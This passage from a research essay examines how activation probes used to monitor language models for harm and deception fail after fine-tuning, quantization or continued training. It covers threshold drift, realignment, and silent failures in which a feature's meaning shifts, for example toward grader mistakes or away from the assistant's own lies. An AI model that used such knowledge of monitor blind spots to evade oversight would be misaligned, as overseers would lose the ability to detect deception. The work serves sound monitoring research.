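Coalescence would require more than the model gaining a third feature for "requests that need caution" while the other two remain. Carol Smith argues in *Conceptual Change* that people can add a more general category above two others just by noticing what they have in common, whereas in coalescence the properties that define the new concept were not essential to either of the old ones.

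In the third invented example, a "false statement" feature becomes a "statement a grader would mark wrong" feature. Developers reward the model according to an automatic grader that is usually right. Imagine 1,000 ordinary statements:

| | Grader would mark it right | Grader would mark it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True statement | 790 | 10 |
| False statement | 10 | 190 |

The old feature fires on the bottom row and the new one on the right-hand column. Each fires on 200 statements, and 190 of these are the same. Anyone labeling the features from a sample of examples would probably call both "false statement". Researchers can tell them apart only by varying one property while holding the other fixed, for instance by showing the model a true statement that contradicts a mistake in the grader's answer key.

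Researchers would have to run the same test on the old checkpoint to rule out the possibility that the feature had always responded to whatever people tend to mark wrong. If it had, the label was inaccurate from the beginning and training did not change what the feature means.

Any of these changes could also leave the old concept in place alongside the new one. A model might acquire the concept "statement a grader would mark wrong" and use it on graded tasks, but continue to use "false statement" in conversation, much as adults who have learned science keep some of their childhood concepts. The old label would still be correct, but the feature it describes would no longer explain everything it used to.

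### Why networks learn broad distinctions first

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) explains how categories divide as a network learns, a process it also calls differentiation. It studies deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. The input $x$ identifies an item, such as a canary, and the output $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$ predicts the item's properties, such as whether it can fly. Training adjusts the two matrices to reduce the squared error of the predictions.

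What the network learns depends on the correlations between items and properties in its training data, $\Sigma^{yx}$. Singular value decomposition, a standard operation on matrices, breaks these correlations into a sum of separate distinctions:

$$\Sigma^{yx} = \sum_j s_j\, u_j v_j^{T}.$$

For each distinction $j$, the vector $v_j$ gives every item's position along it, for example with animals at one end and plants at the other. The vector $u_j$ gives the properties that go with each end, and $s_j$ is the strength of the distinction in the data.

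When training starts from small random weights, the network learns each distinction independently of the others. Its strength in the network, $a_j(t)$, begins at a small value $a_j^0$ and rises along an S-shaped curve to $s_j$:

$$a_j(t) = \frac{s_j\, e^{2 s_j t/\tau}}{e^{2 s_j t/\tau} - 1 + s_j/a_j^0}.$$

The time it takes to get from a small value $\epsilon$ to within $\epsilon$ of $s_j$ is approximately

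$$t_j = \frac{\tau}{s_j} \ln \frac{s_j}{\epsilon},$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. Strong distinctions therefore come first. In a network with only one matrix of weights, the time is $\tau \ln(s_j/\epsilon)$, which hardly depends on strength, and the network learns everything at about the same time.

Saxe and colleagues illustrate this with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose that all four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own: flying, swimming, bark or petals. The decomposition gives four strengths in the proportions 2.65, 1.73, 1 and 1. The strongest corresponds to what all four items share, the next to the distinction between animals and plants, and the two weakest to the distinctions between canary and salmon and between oak and rose. If we use these numbers as the strengths and set $\epsilon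 = 0.01$, the learning times are 2.1τ, 3.0τ, 4.6τ and 4.6τ. With a single matrix of weights, they would all fall between 4.6τ and 5.6τ.

Distinctions between broad categories are stronger in this kind of data because they account for more of the variation across all the items. Item $i$'s position along distinction $j$ in the hidden layer is $\sqrt{a_j(t)}\,v_{ij}$, so the canary and the salmon have nearly the same activations until the network starts to learn the weaker distinction between them.

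This also produces temporary errors. If the starting weights are small enough to keep the stages well separated, the network's prediction that a salmon can fly first rises to 0.25, because one item in four flies. It then rises to 0.5, because one animal in two flies, and falls to zero when the network learns to distinguish canaries from salmon. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to children's belief that worms have bones.

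### Is this differentiation in Carey's sense?

In the theory, the network keeps its broad distinctions when it learns finer ones. Each $a_j$ rises to $s_j$ and stays there. After training, the distinction between animals and plants still adds 0.25 to the prediction that a salmon can fly, and the term that all four items share adds another 0.25. The distinction between canary and salmon subtracts 0.5, which corrects the error without changing what the broad distinction contributes.

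In Carey's differentiation, by contrast, the parent concept disappears. The network that learns to tell canaries from salmon is more like a child who learns to tell collies from poodles and still has the concept "dog". Under the working definitions, the network's change is closer to coexistence.

A small extension of the mathematics shows what it would take to remove a broad distinction. The S-shaped curve solves the equation $\tau\, da/dt = 2a(s - a)$. Suppose that new training data contain the same items but no longer support the distinction, so that $s$ becomes zero. Its strength then shrinks as

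$$a(t) = \frac{a_0}{1 + 2a_0 t/\tau},$$

where $a_0$ is now its strength when the new training begins. In the example, the distinction between animals and plants took 3τ to rise from 0.01. It would take about 50τ to fall back to 0.01. If the new data left these items out altogether, nothing would push the distinction down. A linear network would therefore go through a long period in which an old broad concept was weak but still present. Language models aren't linear and their developers use other training algorithms, so these times do not carry over, but the calculation gives some reason to expect coexistence more often than clean replacement.

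Studies of language models have found a similar order of learning. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, compared the predictions of the small language model GPT-2 after different verbs at 450 checkpoints. Verbs of giving and verbs of motion can both come before "to the", but the next words usually name a person or group after a verb of giving and a place after a verb of motion. The model's predictions began to differ between the two classes about 50 training steps before they began to differ between verbs within each class.

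For the other pair of classes compared, verbs like "speak" and verbs like "spray", both changes began at the same time. A simple baseline that counted which words occur near each verb showed the opposite order, with individual verbs diverging first.

In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026), a transformer trained on an artificial grammar learned the broadest categories by step 24,000, the middle ones by step 69,000 and the finest by step 134,000. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies the analysis of singular values to next-token prediction and also reports that models learn broader categories faster.

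Parent categories seem to survive as well. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) read the relation between a category and its members from the activations of four trained models, and steered predictions with the directions they found. Pretraining therefore looks more like the process Saxe and colleagues describe than like Carey's differentiation. To find differentiation in Carey's sense, researchers would have to look for a parent concept that a model used and later stopped using.

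### Where the analogy is weak

Psychologists decide whether a concept has changed by looking at its place in a person's theory, and a network has no explicit theory. Researchers can instead measure features' effects and the relations between features, but these measurements don't separate a concept's core from its periphery. When children reanalyse "baby", they change their minds about which properties explain the others. The invented "false statement" feature changes in a more limited way, because it only comes to depend on a different property. Brigandt (2004), in *Conceptual Role Semantics, the Theory Theory, and Conceptual Change*, observes that even psychologists who define concepts by mental theories are "still relatively unclear" about what a mental theory is.

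Carey also says that when differentiation makes two systems incommensurable, it always comes with coalescence elsewhere in the same system. The working definitions don't require this of a model, so one feature could divide while its neighbours stayed the same.

Features also change by degrees. In Wilam's code model, the keyword "for" is one token when indented and another when not. The overlap between the two tokens' neuron sets was 44% of the maximum possible at the first checkpoint and 59% at the last. The overlap grew for all twelve such keywords, but no pair merged. The definitions don't specify how much overlap counts as coalescence, or how weak an old effect must be before nothing plays the old role.

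Brigandt accepts the same uncertainty about human concepts. He treats a concept as a cluster of similar roles in inference and explanation, and says there are two concepts when the inferences or explanations differ in ways that matter for one's purpose. For someone monitoring a model, the differences that matter are those that affect what the monitor is supposed to catch.

Finally, a concept may not correspond to a single direction. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, measured how consistent a concept's direction is across contexts. They subtracted a network's average activation for circles from its average for squares, once for red shapes and once for blue ones, and took the cosine $\alpha$ of the angle between the two differences. If $\alpha$ is 1, shape has the same direction in both colours. In a network trained on images of coloured shapes, $\alpha$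 did not rise steadily during training, and it levelled off well below 1. In their simplest linear model, its final value is

$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1 - \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1 + \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}.$$

Here $\nu_x$ is the strength of the interaction between shape and colour in the inputs, divided by the strength of shape itself, and $\nu_y$ is the same ratio for the target outputs.

The formula suggests how the invented "deception" feature might divide. Here, honest and deceptive statements replace squares and circles, and fiction and the assistant's own speech replace the colours. If further training requires different responses to deception in the two settings, $\nu_y$ rises. With $\nu_x$ at 0.25, raising $\nu_y$ from 0.04 to 1 lowers the final $\alpha$ from 0.82 to 0.33. The two directions would then be about 70 degrees apart. If they were equally long, their average would still have a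 cosine of 0.82 with each, so a researcher looking for a single "deception" direction would probably still find one.

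## Why can a monitor fail when the concept it reads is intact?

Representational drift moves a model's activations without changing what its concepts mean. A frozen probe's label stays correct, but the probe may miss harmful prompts or flag harmless ones. How badly it fails depends on how the activations moved, and the most common measure of a probe's quality doesn't detect some of the worst failures.

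### Shifting, stretching and turning

Suppose that an update turns every activation by a rotation $R$, stretches it by a factor $a$ and shifts it by $t$, so that $x' = aRx + t$. A frozen probe with weights $w$ and offset $b$ now gives the score

$$s' = w \cdot x' + b = a\,(R^{T}w)\cdot x + w \cdot t + b.$$

The shift adds the same amount, $w \cdot t$, to every score. The stretch spreads the scores out or moves them closer together. The rotation changes what the probe measures, because $R^{T}w$ points in a different direction from $w$.

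Suppose a probe's scores on harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores on harmful prompts follow one with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of harmless prompts (the false-alarm rate) and 75% of harmful ones (the detection rate). Together, these two rates are the probe's operating point. Most studies instead report the AUC, which is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one and doesn't depend on any threshold. Here it is $\Phi(3/\sqrt{2}) = 0.983$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

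| Change | False alarms | Detection | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Scores shift up by 1.3 | 15% | 98% | 0.983 |
| Scores shift down by 1.3 | 0.01% | 26% | 0.983 |
| Scores stretch by 1.5 | 6% | 93% | 0.983 |
| Activations rotate by 30° | 1% | 61% | 0.967 |
| Activations rotate by 60° | 1% | 20% | 0.856 |

A shift of 1.3 in either direction does not change the AUC, because harmful and harmless scores move together. But the upward shift multiplies false alarms by 15, and the downward shift makes the monitor miss most harmful prompts. The rotation rows assume that the activations spread equally in every direction and rotate around the center of the harmless ones. Real activations are unlikely to rotate around that point, so a rotation will usually also shift the scores.

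In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) tested the same distinction on constructed data. A pure shift left the AUC unchanged, but accuracy at the old threshold fell from 73.5% to 55.0%. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift. When the signal weakened relative to the noise, as it does in the rotation rows, a new threshold recovered only 17–37% of the loss.

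### Which updates lower the AUC?

Duan ran the broadest test of frozen probes, using two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. The probes covered harmfulness, high-stakes situations, personal information and refusal-compliance. Duan trained each probe at six layers, five times per layer on different subsamples, and tested it after up to twelve updates. Duan completed 2,520 of the 2,880 planned combinations because some quantized versions of Gemma were not publicly available.

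Some of the updates quantized the model, which means storing it at lower precision. The others added adapters trained for general instructions, safety or removing personal information from text. Below, a "large drop" means a fall in AUC of at least 0.05.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Large drops | AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
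| Quantization of weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Adapter merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| Adapter on a quantized model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merging an adapter into the weights made almost no difference, so the damage came from the training, not from how the adapter was attached. Quantization is meant to preserve what the model computes and fine-tuning is not, which Duan suggests explains their different effects.

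Damage varied almost as much between monitors as between updates. Large drops occurred in 57.1% of cells for personal information, 35.9% for harmfulness, 21.0% for high-stakes situations and 7.9% for refusal-compliance. The refusal-compliance probes rarely had large drops even though some adapters retrained the model's refusals, so training a behaviour doesn't necessarily damage the probe for it. The personal-information probes were weaker from the start, with a median AUC of 0.848 against 0.993 for refusal-compliance. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions also trained the model to handle personal information differently, and Duan thinks part of the damage reflects a change in the very thing those probes read.

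To find out whether the information had survived, Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cells. The new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC. Duan then tried to repair the old probes by realignment, which means running the same unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model, fitting a map $A$ from the new activations back to the old ones, and applying the frozen probe to $Ax'$. In a separate grid of 216 cells, 105 needed no repair and realignment repaired all of the other 111.

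Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained half its lost AUC or rose above 0.70. This was a lenient standard, and the recoveries were often nearly complete. The personal-information probes started at about 0.855 and lost 0.13 to 0.15, and the best realignment brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861. When Duan shuffled the pairs of activations before fitting the map, the probes got worse, so the repair depended on pairing activations from the same prompt.

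This is good evidence that most of the damage was drift, but weaker evidence that the concepts kept their meaning, because a new probe's success shows only that the information is available. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) similarly reports that when developers train a model to lower a frozen probe's score, that probe stops flagging the behaviour but a new one still detects the property.

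### Drift during longer training

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), which is mainly about text explanations of activations, reports faster decay in small models. Probes that worked at one checkpoint fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, with all three random seeds. Probes also failed completely when Dingeto moved them between models trained from different seeds. An affine map (a linear map plus a shift) restored the original performance in all nine cases. Fitting it took about 7,000 pairs of activations and no labels.

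Dingeto then restricted the map to see how the activations had moved. A pure rotation recovered about half the loss. Nearly full recovery also required stretching or skewing the activations along 16 to 64 independent directions, while corrections along only one or four directions achieved almost nothing. This breakdown covers three pairs of models, and only one pair consists of an earlier and a later checkpoint of the same model, but it shows that drift can be more complicated than the single rotation and uniform stretch in the formula above.

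A simple map may work even between models of different sizes. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used affine maps to transfer probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoder weights from one language model to another. This makes it less surprising that a map can connect two checkpoints of one model.

Some changes cannot be corrected with a map. In another experiment, Dingeto trained a 160-million-parameter model with extra output heads that kept 64 chosen words easy to read from its activations, then continued training without the heads. A newly fitted probe identified the correct word 99.1% of the time at the start of the continued training, 32.0% after 250 steps and 16.9% after 2,000. The information had become hard for any linear probe to read, so correcting for movement would not have helped. Training a new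 probe distinguishes this loss from drift.

### Large rotations that did little harm

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a distilled reasoning model. DeepSeek made the distilled models by fine-tuning the base models on about 800,000 examples curated with a stronger model.

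The probes' training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests in which both kinds contain alarming words, such as the safe request "How can I kill a Python process?" Tsatsos defined each model's safety direction as its average activation for unsafe prompts minus its average for safe ones. This direction rotated by 17° to 35° between base model and successor, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on types of XSTest prompt left out of training, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a separate set of prompts. These estimates are uncertain enough that AUC may have fallen by a few hundredths in some of the models.

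If the activations formed two equal round clouds and the rotation were the only problem, a probe would keep a share $\cos\theta$ of the available separation between them. For the distilled models, that would be 82–86%, but the probes kept 88–98%, probably because part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights and so didn't affect the score. This pattern was mixed for the chat models, and Tsatsos treats it as exploratory.

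Tsatsos also built 38 comparison directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Distillation rotated most of them about as much as it rotated the harmfulness direction. A rotation of 30° is therefore poor evidence that the concept of harmfulness has changed.

The probes' decisions changed even though their AUC stayed stable. At their default threshold, they flagged 29–42% of harmless but alarming prompts in the base models and 38–68% in the distilled ones.

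### False alarms at a frozen threshold

Shire and Kim measured this problem directly. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and placed the probe at the layer where it had worked best on the earlier model. Their main results cover 16 updates between public models, two of which they also tested on a second dataset, for 18 cases in total. They counted a probe as failing if its false-alarm rate at least doubled or at least halved.

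By this standard, 11 of the 18 failed, ten with more false alarms and one with fewer. The largest rise in the false-alarm rate was from 1.01% to 15.12%, about what a shift of 1.3 produces in the worked case. No AUC changed by more than 0.0058, and all 18 would have passed Duan's criteria.

| Update | False alarms, as a multiple of the old rate | Detection | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
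| OLMo 2 7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, base models | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The multiples are averages over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts, so the first is 17.4 rather than 15. In all ten cases with more false alarms, the probe also caught more harmful prompts. The Mistral chat update had the opposite effect, and the probe caught half as many harmful prompts as before. The AUC does not distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

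Comparing the two models' activations as a whole didn't help either. A standard similarity score between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which is 1 for a perfect match, was at least 0.993 at every layer, even though false alarms more than tripled.

Most of the damage came from changes in the mean and spread of the monitor's scores. Shire and Kim took the old scores of harmless prompts, rescaled them to the new mean and standard deviation, and counted how many crossed the threshold. For the nine updates in their second group, at seven layers each, this matched the real change in false alarms to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases. Using the new mean alone matched 46. Among the 22 cases where the rate had clearly moved, using both matched 17 and using the mean alone matched 9, so the change in spread matters too. The calculation uses scores from the updated model, so it can explain the failures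 but not predict them before the update.

A large shift in activations can impair a probe even when the shift is nearly at right angles to the probe's direction. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B on a general instruction dataset and on a safety dataset. At one layer, after 25 steps of safety training, the average harmless activation had moved 51 units with a cosine of 0.041 to the probe's direction, which put it about 2.1 units closer to the harmful side. General training moved it 29 units with a cosine of −0.001, or about 0.04 units the other way. Across layers, the error in the false-alarm rate, measured on a logarithmic scale, was between five and six times as large after safety training as after general training.

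Each of these results comes from a single training run. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards what the probe classifies as harmful. That might be drift, or the model might have become more likely to treat harmless prompts as possibly harmful. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

### A check without labels, and a new threshold

After an update, a deployer may have no newly labelled prompts but will often have kept the harmless ones used to set the threshold. Shire and Kim's check runs these through the updated model and compares the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores before and after. Treating the scores as normally distributed, it estimates how much the false-alarm rate at threshold $T$ has changed:

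$$G = \frac{1 - \Phi\big((T - \mu_{\text{new}})/\sigma_{\text{new}}\big)}{1 - \Phi\big((T - \mu_{\text{old}})/\sigma_{\text{old}}\big)}.$$

In the worked case, $T$ is 2.33 and the mean moves from 0 to 1.3, so $G$ is about 15. The check raises an alarm when $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

Shire and Kim tested the estimate on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. It flagged 91.8% of the failures and cleared 89.8% of the rest. A check based on Duan's AUC criteria flagged 1.9% of the failures. Counting how many stored prompts crossed the threshold worked about as well as the estimate, flagging 93.6% of the failures and clearing 88.6% of the rest. A general statistical test for any change in the scores flagged 96.6% of the failures but cleared only 54.3% of the rest, because many changes in the scores barely change the false-alarm rate.

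The simplest repair is to reset the threshold. The deployer scores the stored harmless prompts with the updated model and moves the threshold to the score where the top 1% begins, which would be 3.63 in the worked case. In the nine cases where Shire and Kim report this repair, the average false-alarm rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

Resetting the threshold doesn't always restore the old detection rate. For the first Mistral update in the table, detection was 40% before the update, 79% after it with the frozen threshold, and 35% after the reset. The rate rose to 79% because the probe flagged many more prompts, both harmful and harmless. The reset also uses no harmful prompts, so it can't show whether the probe has become worse at catching them.

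The stored prompts must also resemble the ones the monitor will run on. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) set a threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate on harmless prompts from one dataset, then found a higher rate on XSTest's safe prompts. They recommend using harmless prompts from the setting where the monitor will be used.

### Why realignment can leave the threshold wrong

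Realignment seems to offer more than a reset, because it is meant to move the activations back to where they were when the probe was trained. Shire and Kim tested two kinds of map, each fitted on stored harmless prompts. One allowed only rotations and reflections. The other was ridge regression, which allows any linear map but penalises large weights. Both kept the AUC acceptable in every case, as the frozen probes had already done.

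The false-alarm rate, however, often remained more than a factor of 1.5 away from its target. With ridge regression, this happened in all nine cases in the first group, all nine in the second and all nine of Shire and Kim's own fine-tuned models. With rotation, it happened in six, four and three of the nine, respectively.

Fitting the map makes the new activations resemble the old ones on average, across thousands of numbers, but a 1% threshold depends on where the highest-scoring 10 of 1,000 harmless prompts fall along one direction. In the worked case, a realigned mean that is 0.2 standard deviations too high raises the false alarm rate from 1% to 1.7%, while a spread that is 10% too narrow lowers it to 0.5%. Neither error changes the AUC if the harmful scores are off in the same way.

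Ridge regression is prone to the second mistake because its penalty pulls predictions towards the average. Alpman and Altun found a related problem when they transferred probes between six models. Ridge regression and other flexible maps reproduced the sample activations better than a rotation did, but the probes transferred through them worked less well. The flexible maps had shrunk some directions much more than others, which distorted the direction the probe needed.

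This seems to conflict with Dingeto's finding that rotation recovers only half the loss. The amount of data may explain part of the difference. Dingeto had about 7,000 pairs of activations from small models. Shire and Kim fitted their maps on only 1,000 prompts, for models whose activations have around 4,000 numbers. A general linear map between activations of that size has some 16 million entries, far too many for 1,000 prompts to determine. But Alpman and Altun found rotation better even with 20,000 sentences, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. A deployer still needs to measure the false-alarm rate after applying whichever map they choose, and may have to reset the threshold.

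Another option is to train the probe on a representation that drift affects less. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) replaced each activation with its angles to the activations of several hundred fixed example prompts. These angles stay the same if an update rotates all the activations or scales them uniformly, although a shift can still change them. Following Duan's set-up on two Qwen2.5 models, they found that probes trained on these angles withstood quantization and fine-tuning better than ordinary probes.

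The method failed when Bakker and Louizos used it to transfer a probe for correct mathematical answers to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The transferred probe's AUC was about 0.52, close to guessing, while a probe trained on that model reached about 0.78. The information was therefore present in the model, but the transferred probe could not detect it from the angles.

### Why the studies give different pictures

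| Study | Update | What the probe reads | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan | Quantization and adapters | Last token of a chat-formatted prompt, at six fixed layers | AUC |
| Dingeto | Continued training of small models | One chosen position and layer | Accuracy |
| Tsatsos | Base model to chat or distilled model | Average of the last eight tokens of raw text, at the best layer | AUC |
| Shire and Kim | Base to chat, new versions and stages of post-training | Average over the prompt, as raw text or in chat format, at the best layer | False alarms at the old threshold |

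Much of the apparent disagreement comes from what each study measured. Tsatsos's probes survived as measured by AUC, but many of their decisions changed. Duan's reassuring results for quantization are also based on AUC, so they don't show that a frozen threshold would still work. Varshney points out that some quantization methods add offsets to the activations, a kind of change that may not show up in AUC.

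The choice of layer also matters. Duan included all six layers, while Tsatsos concentrated on the layers where the probes worked best, as did Shire and Kim. Away from the best layer, Shire and Kim saw AUC fall by as much as 0.106.

The kind of update only partly explains how much a monitor degrades. Distillation on hundreds of thousands of examples barely changed the AUC of Tsatsos's probes, whereas small adapters often damaged Duan's probes. In Shire and Kim's fine-tuning runs, the false-alarm error was largest after 25 steps and smaller after 100 and 400. Their adapters lowered AUC by a median of 0.009, compared with 0.037 in Duan's study. The two studies used different models, tasks, data and amounts of training, and Shire and Kim do not explain the gap.

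Input format also makes comparison harder. Eight of the nine cases in Shire and Kim's first group failed, but only three of the nine in the second did. The first group mostly compared base models with chat models and gave both raw text. The second compared models that were nearly all chat models already and used each one's own chat format. Because the groups differ in both model type and input format, we can't tell from the results which difference mattered.

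Three updates in the second group changed the prompt format as well as the model. Two of them increased false alarms when the probe averaged over the user's words. When Shire and Kim instead read the last token of the formatted prompt and chose the layer again, none of the three updates increased false alarms, and two greatly reduced them. A deployer therefore has to test a probe with the prompt format, token position, layer and threshold that the monitor will use.

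## Which changes of meaning would break a monitor without any warning?

A monitor's owner can often detect drift by running stored prompts through the updated model, but this check can miss a change in what the monitored concept means. Adding numbers to the three invented examples of "deception", "false statement" and "harmful request" shows how small the visible effect of such a change can be.

### A split that the average hides

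Suppose a company tests its "deception" alarm on 1,000 lies, 980 told by fictional characters and 20 by the assistant, and the alarm catches 95% of each group. Further training then splits the model's concept of deception into narrower ones, and the direction the alarm reads now mostly tracks lies in fiction.

| | Lies tested | Caught before | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told by fictional characters | 980 | 931 (95%) | 931 (95%) |
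| Told by the assistant | 20 | 19 (95%) | 2 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 950 (95.0%) | 933 (93.3%) |

The alarm now misses almost every lie the company cares about, yet its overall detection rate has fallen by only 1.7 points. If the company drew a fresh sample of lies for each test, the difference between two tests would have a standard error of about one point, so a fall of this size could easily happen by chance.

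The overall AUC would hide the split just as well. When both groups of lies are compared with the same honest statements, the overall AUC is the average of the two groups' AUCs, weighted by size. The assistant's lies are only 2% of the lies, so if their AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.50 (no better than guessing), the overall AUC would fall by less than 0.01. Duan counted a fall as large only if it was at least 0.05.

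In radiology, a model's overall score hid its weaker performance on one group of patients. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a chest drain and 0.77 for cases without one. A drain is the usual treatment, so the model did worse on untreated patients, who are in the most danger but made up only 20% of the cases. A radiologist noticed the problem while looking through the model's errors, and had to label the drains before anyone could measure it.

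According to *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), the standard practice is to break down such scores by recorded attributes, like a patient's age and sex. A company that breaks down its alarm's scores by language or customer could still miss a difference between the scores on fiction and those on the assistant's own statements.

### A feature that learns the grader's mistakes

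Reanalysis can have an even smaller effect on the score. Suppose the "false statement" feature comes to fire on whatever the grader would mark wrong, and the grader is mistaken about 10 of the 1,000 statements in a test set. If people have labelled the statements correctly, the changed feature scores 99% overall but 0% on those 10. A separate monitor would be most useful on these statements, because the grader already judges the others correctly.

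The result is worse if the labels come from the grader. A feature that tracked falsehood perfectly would then score 99%, because it would disagree with the grader 10 times. The changed feature would score 100%, so the owner would see a slight improvement. A probe retrained on the grader's labels would also look perfect.

A similar ambiguity exists in models without further training. A model's own judgement of an answer usually matches whether the answer is correct, so a probe trained on correct and incorrect answers could be detecting correctness or the model's judgement. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, built cases in which the two conflict. When the model was confident and wrong, directions derived from correctness labels often ranked incorrect answers the model endorsed above correct answers it rejected.

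### Two concepts behind one alarm

Coalescence, the merging of two features, is easier to notice because it can raise the false alarm rate. For example, suppose a "harmful request" alarm flags 100 of 10,000 harmless prompts, including 1 of the 100 that resemble tests. If the feature it reads then merges with "request that looks like a test", the alarm might flag 90 of those 100 prompts and still flag 99 of the other 9,900. False alarms would rise from 100 to 189, or from 1% to 1.89%.

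An automatic check might miss this. Shire and Kim counted a false-alarm rate as damaged only if it at least doubled or fell by at least half, and an increase to 1.89 times the old rate is just below that threshold. People who read the flagged prompts would be more likely to notice, because almost half of the false alarms would now resemble tests, compared with one in a hundred before.

The effect also depends on how many of the prompts resemble tests. If only 10 in 10,000 did, the false-alarm rate would be 1.09%. In a safety evaluation made up entirely of harmless prompts that resemble tests, it would be 90%.

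### When a failure is silent

In all three examples, the score can change only through texts on which the monitor's decision has changed. Let $T$ be the retained test set, $h_{\text{old}}(x)$ and $h_{\text{new}}(x)$ the monitor's decisions on text $x$ before and after training, and $S$ the share of decisions that match the labels. Then

$$|S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{old}}| \le \frac{|\{x \in T : h_{\text{old}}(x) \neq h_{\text{new}}(x)\}|}{|T|}.$$

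If the monitor's other decisions stay the same, the limit is 17 in 1,000 for the split, 10 in 1,000 for the reanalysis and 89 in 10,000 for the merger. The scores in the examples change by exactly these amounts.

A failure therefore goes unnoticed when the retained test set has no cases where the old and new meanings disagree. A few such cases may not prompt anyone to investigate. The labels must also follow the old meaning, or the change will look like an improvement, as it does with the grader's labels.

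A large test set is only a partial safeguard. If the two meanings differ on one text in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Real test sets probably contain fewer such texts than a random sample would, because people tend to choose examples that are easy to label.

A direction's meaning can also change within a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a "factuality" direction in Google's Gemma 3 27B using general yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then replayed a conversation about machine consciousness to the model. The direction still separated true from false answers to the general questions, but for questions about the conversation's own topic, such as whether the model has subjective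 experiences, it ranked false answers as more factual than true ones. A test set of general questions would have missed this. The change came from context, since the weights stayed the same, but a monitor's owner would face the same problem if it came from training.

### Alarms, dashboards, steering and rewards

Which change goes unnoticed also depends on what people use the feature for.

| Use | Differentiation | Reanalysis | Coalescence |
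|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Silent if the tests contain few of the missed cases | Silent if the tests lack the grader's mistakes | Often noticed through extra false alarms |
| Dashboard | Looks like less deception | Silent, because the total hardly moves | Looks like more harmful requests |
| Steering or ablation | Silent if people check only the part that still responds | Silent if the grader judges the results | Silent, because the edit still has its expected effect |
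| Part of the reward | Silent, because the score falls as intended | Silent if the grader also measures success | Silent unless someone tests the other concept |

People usually review only what a monitor flags, so they see extra false alarms but not the lies it misses.

A dashboard is more vulnerable because it usually has no correct answers to compare with. In the earlier table of 1,000 statements, the old and new versions of "false statement" each fired on 200, so reanalysis would leave the dashboard's count unchanged. Differentiation would lower the count. If 100 transcripts contained fictional lies and another 100 contained lies by the assistant, the number flagged would drop from 190 to 105, and developers might wrongly conclude that the model had become more honest.

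Coalescence is most dangerous in steering. Suppose a developer removes the "test" feature to see whether the model still refuses harmful requests when it doesn't suspect a test. Before this feature merges with the one that recognises harm, the refusals continue. Afterwards, the same edit removes both, and the refusals stop. The developer would probably infer, mistakenly, that the model had refused only because it suspected a test.

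Differentiation can instead make an edit too weak. If "deception" splits into two directions about 70 degrees apart, as in the earlier calculation, removing their average direction leaves each with 58% of its length. The developer might see less deception and assume the edit had removed the concept. A direction's effect can also vary without any training. Lampinen and colleagues found that steering along the same direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

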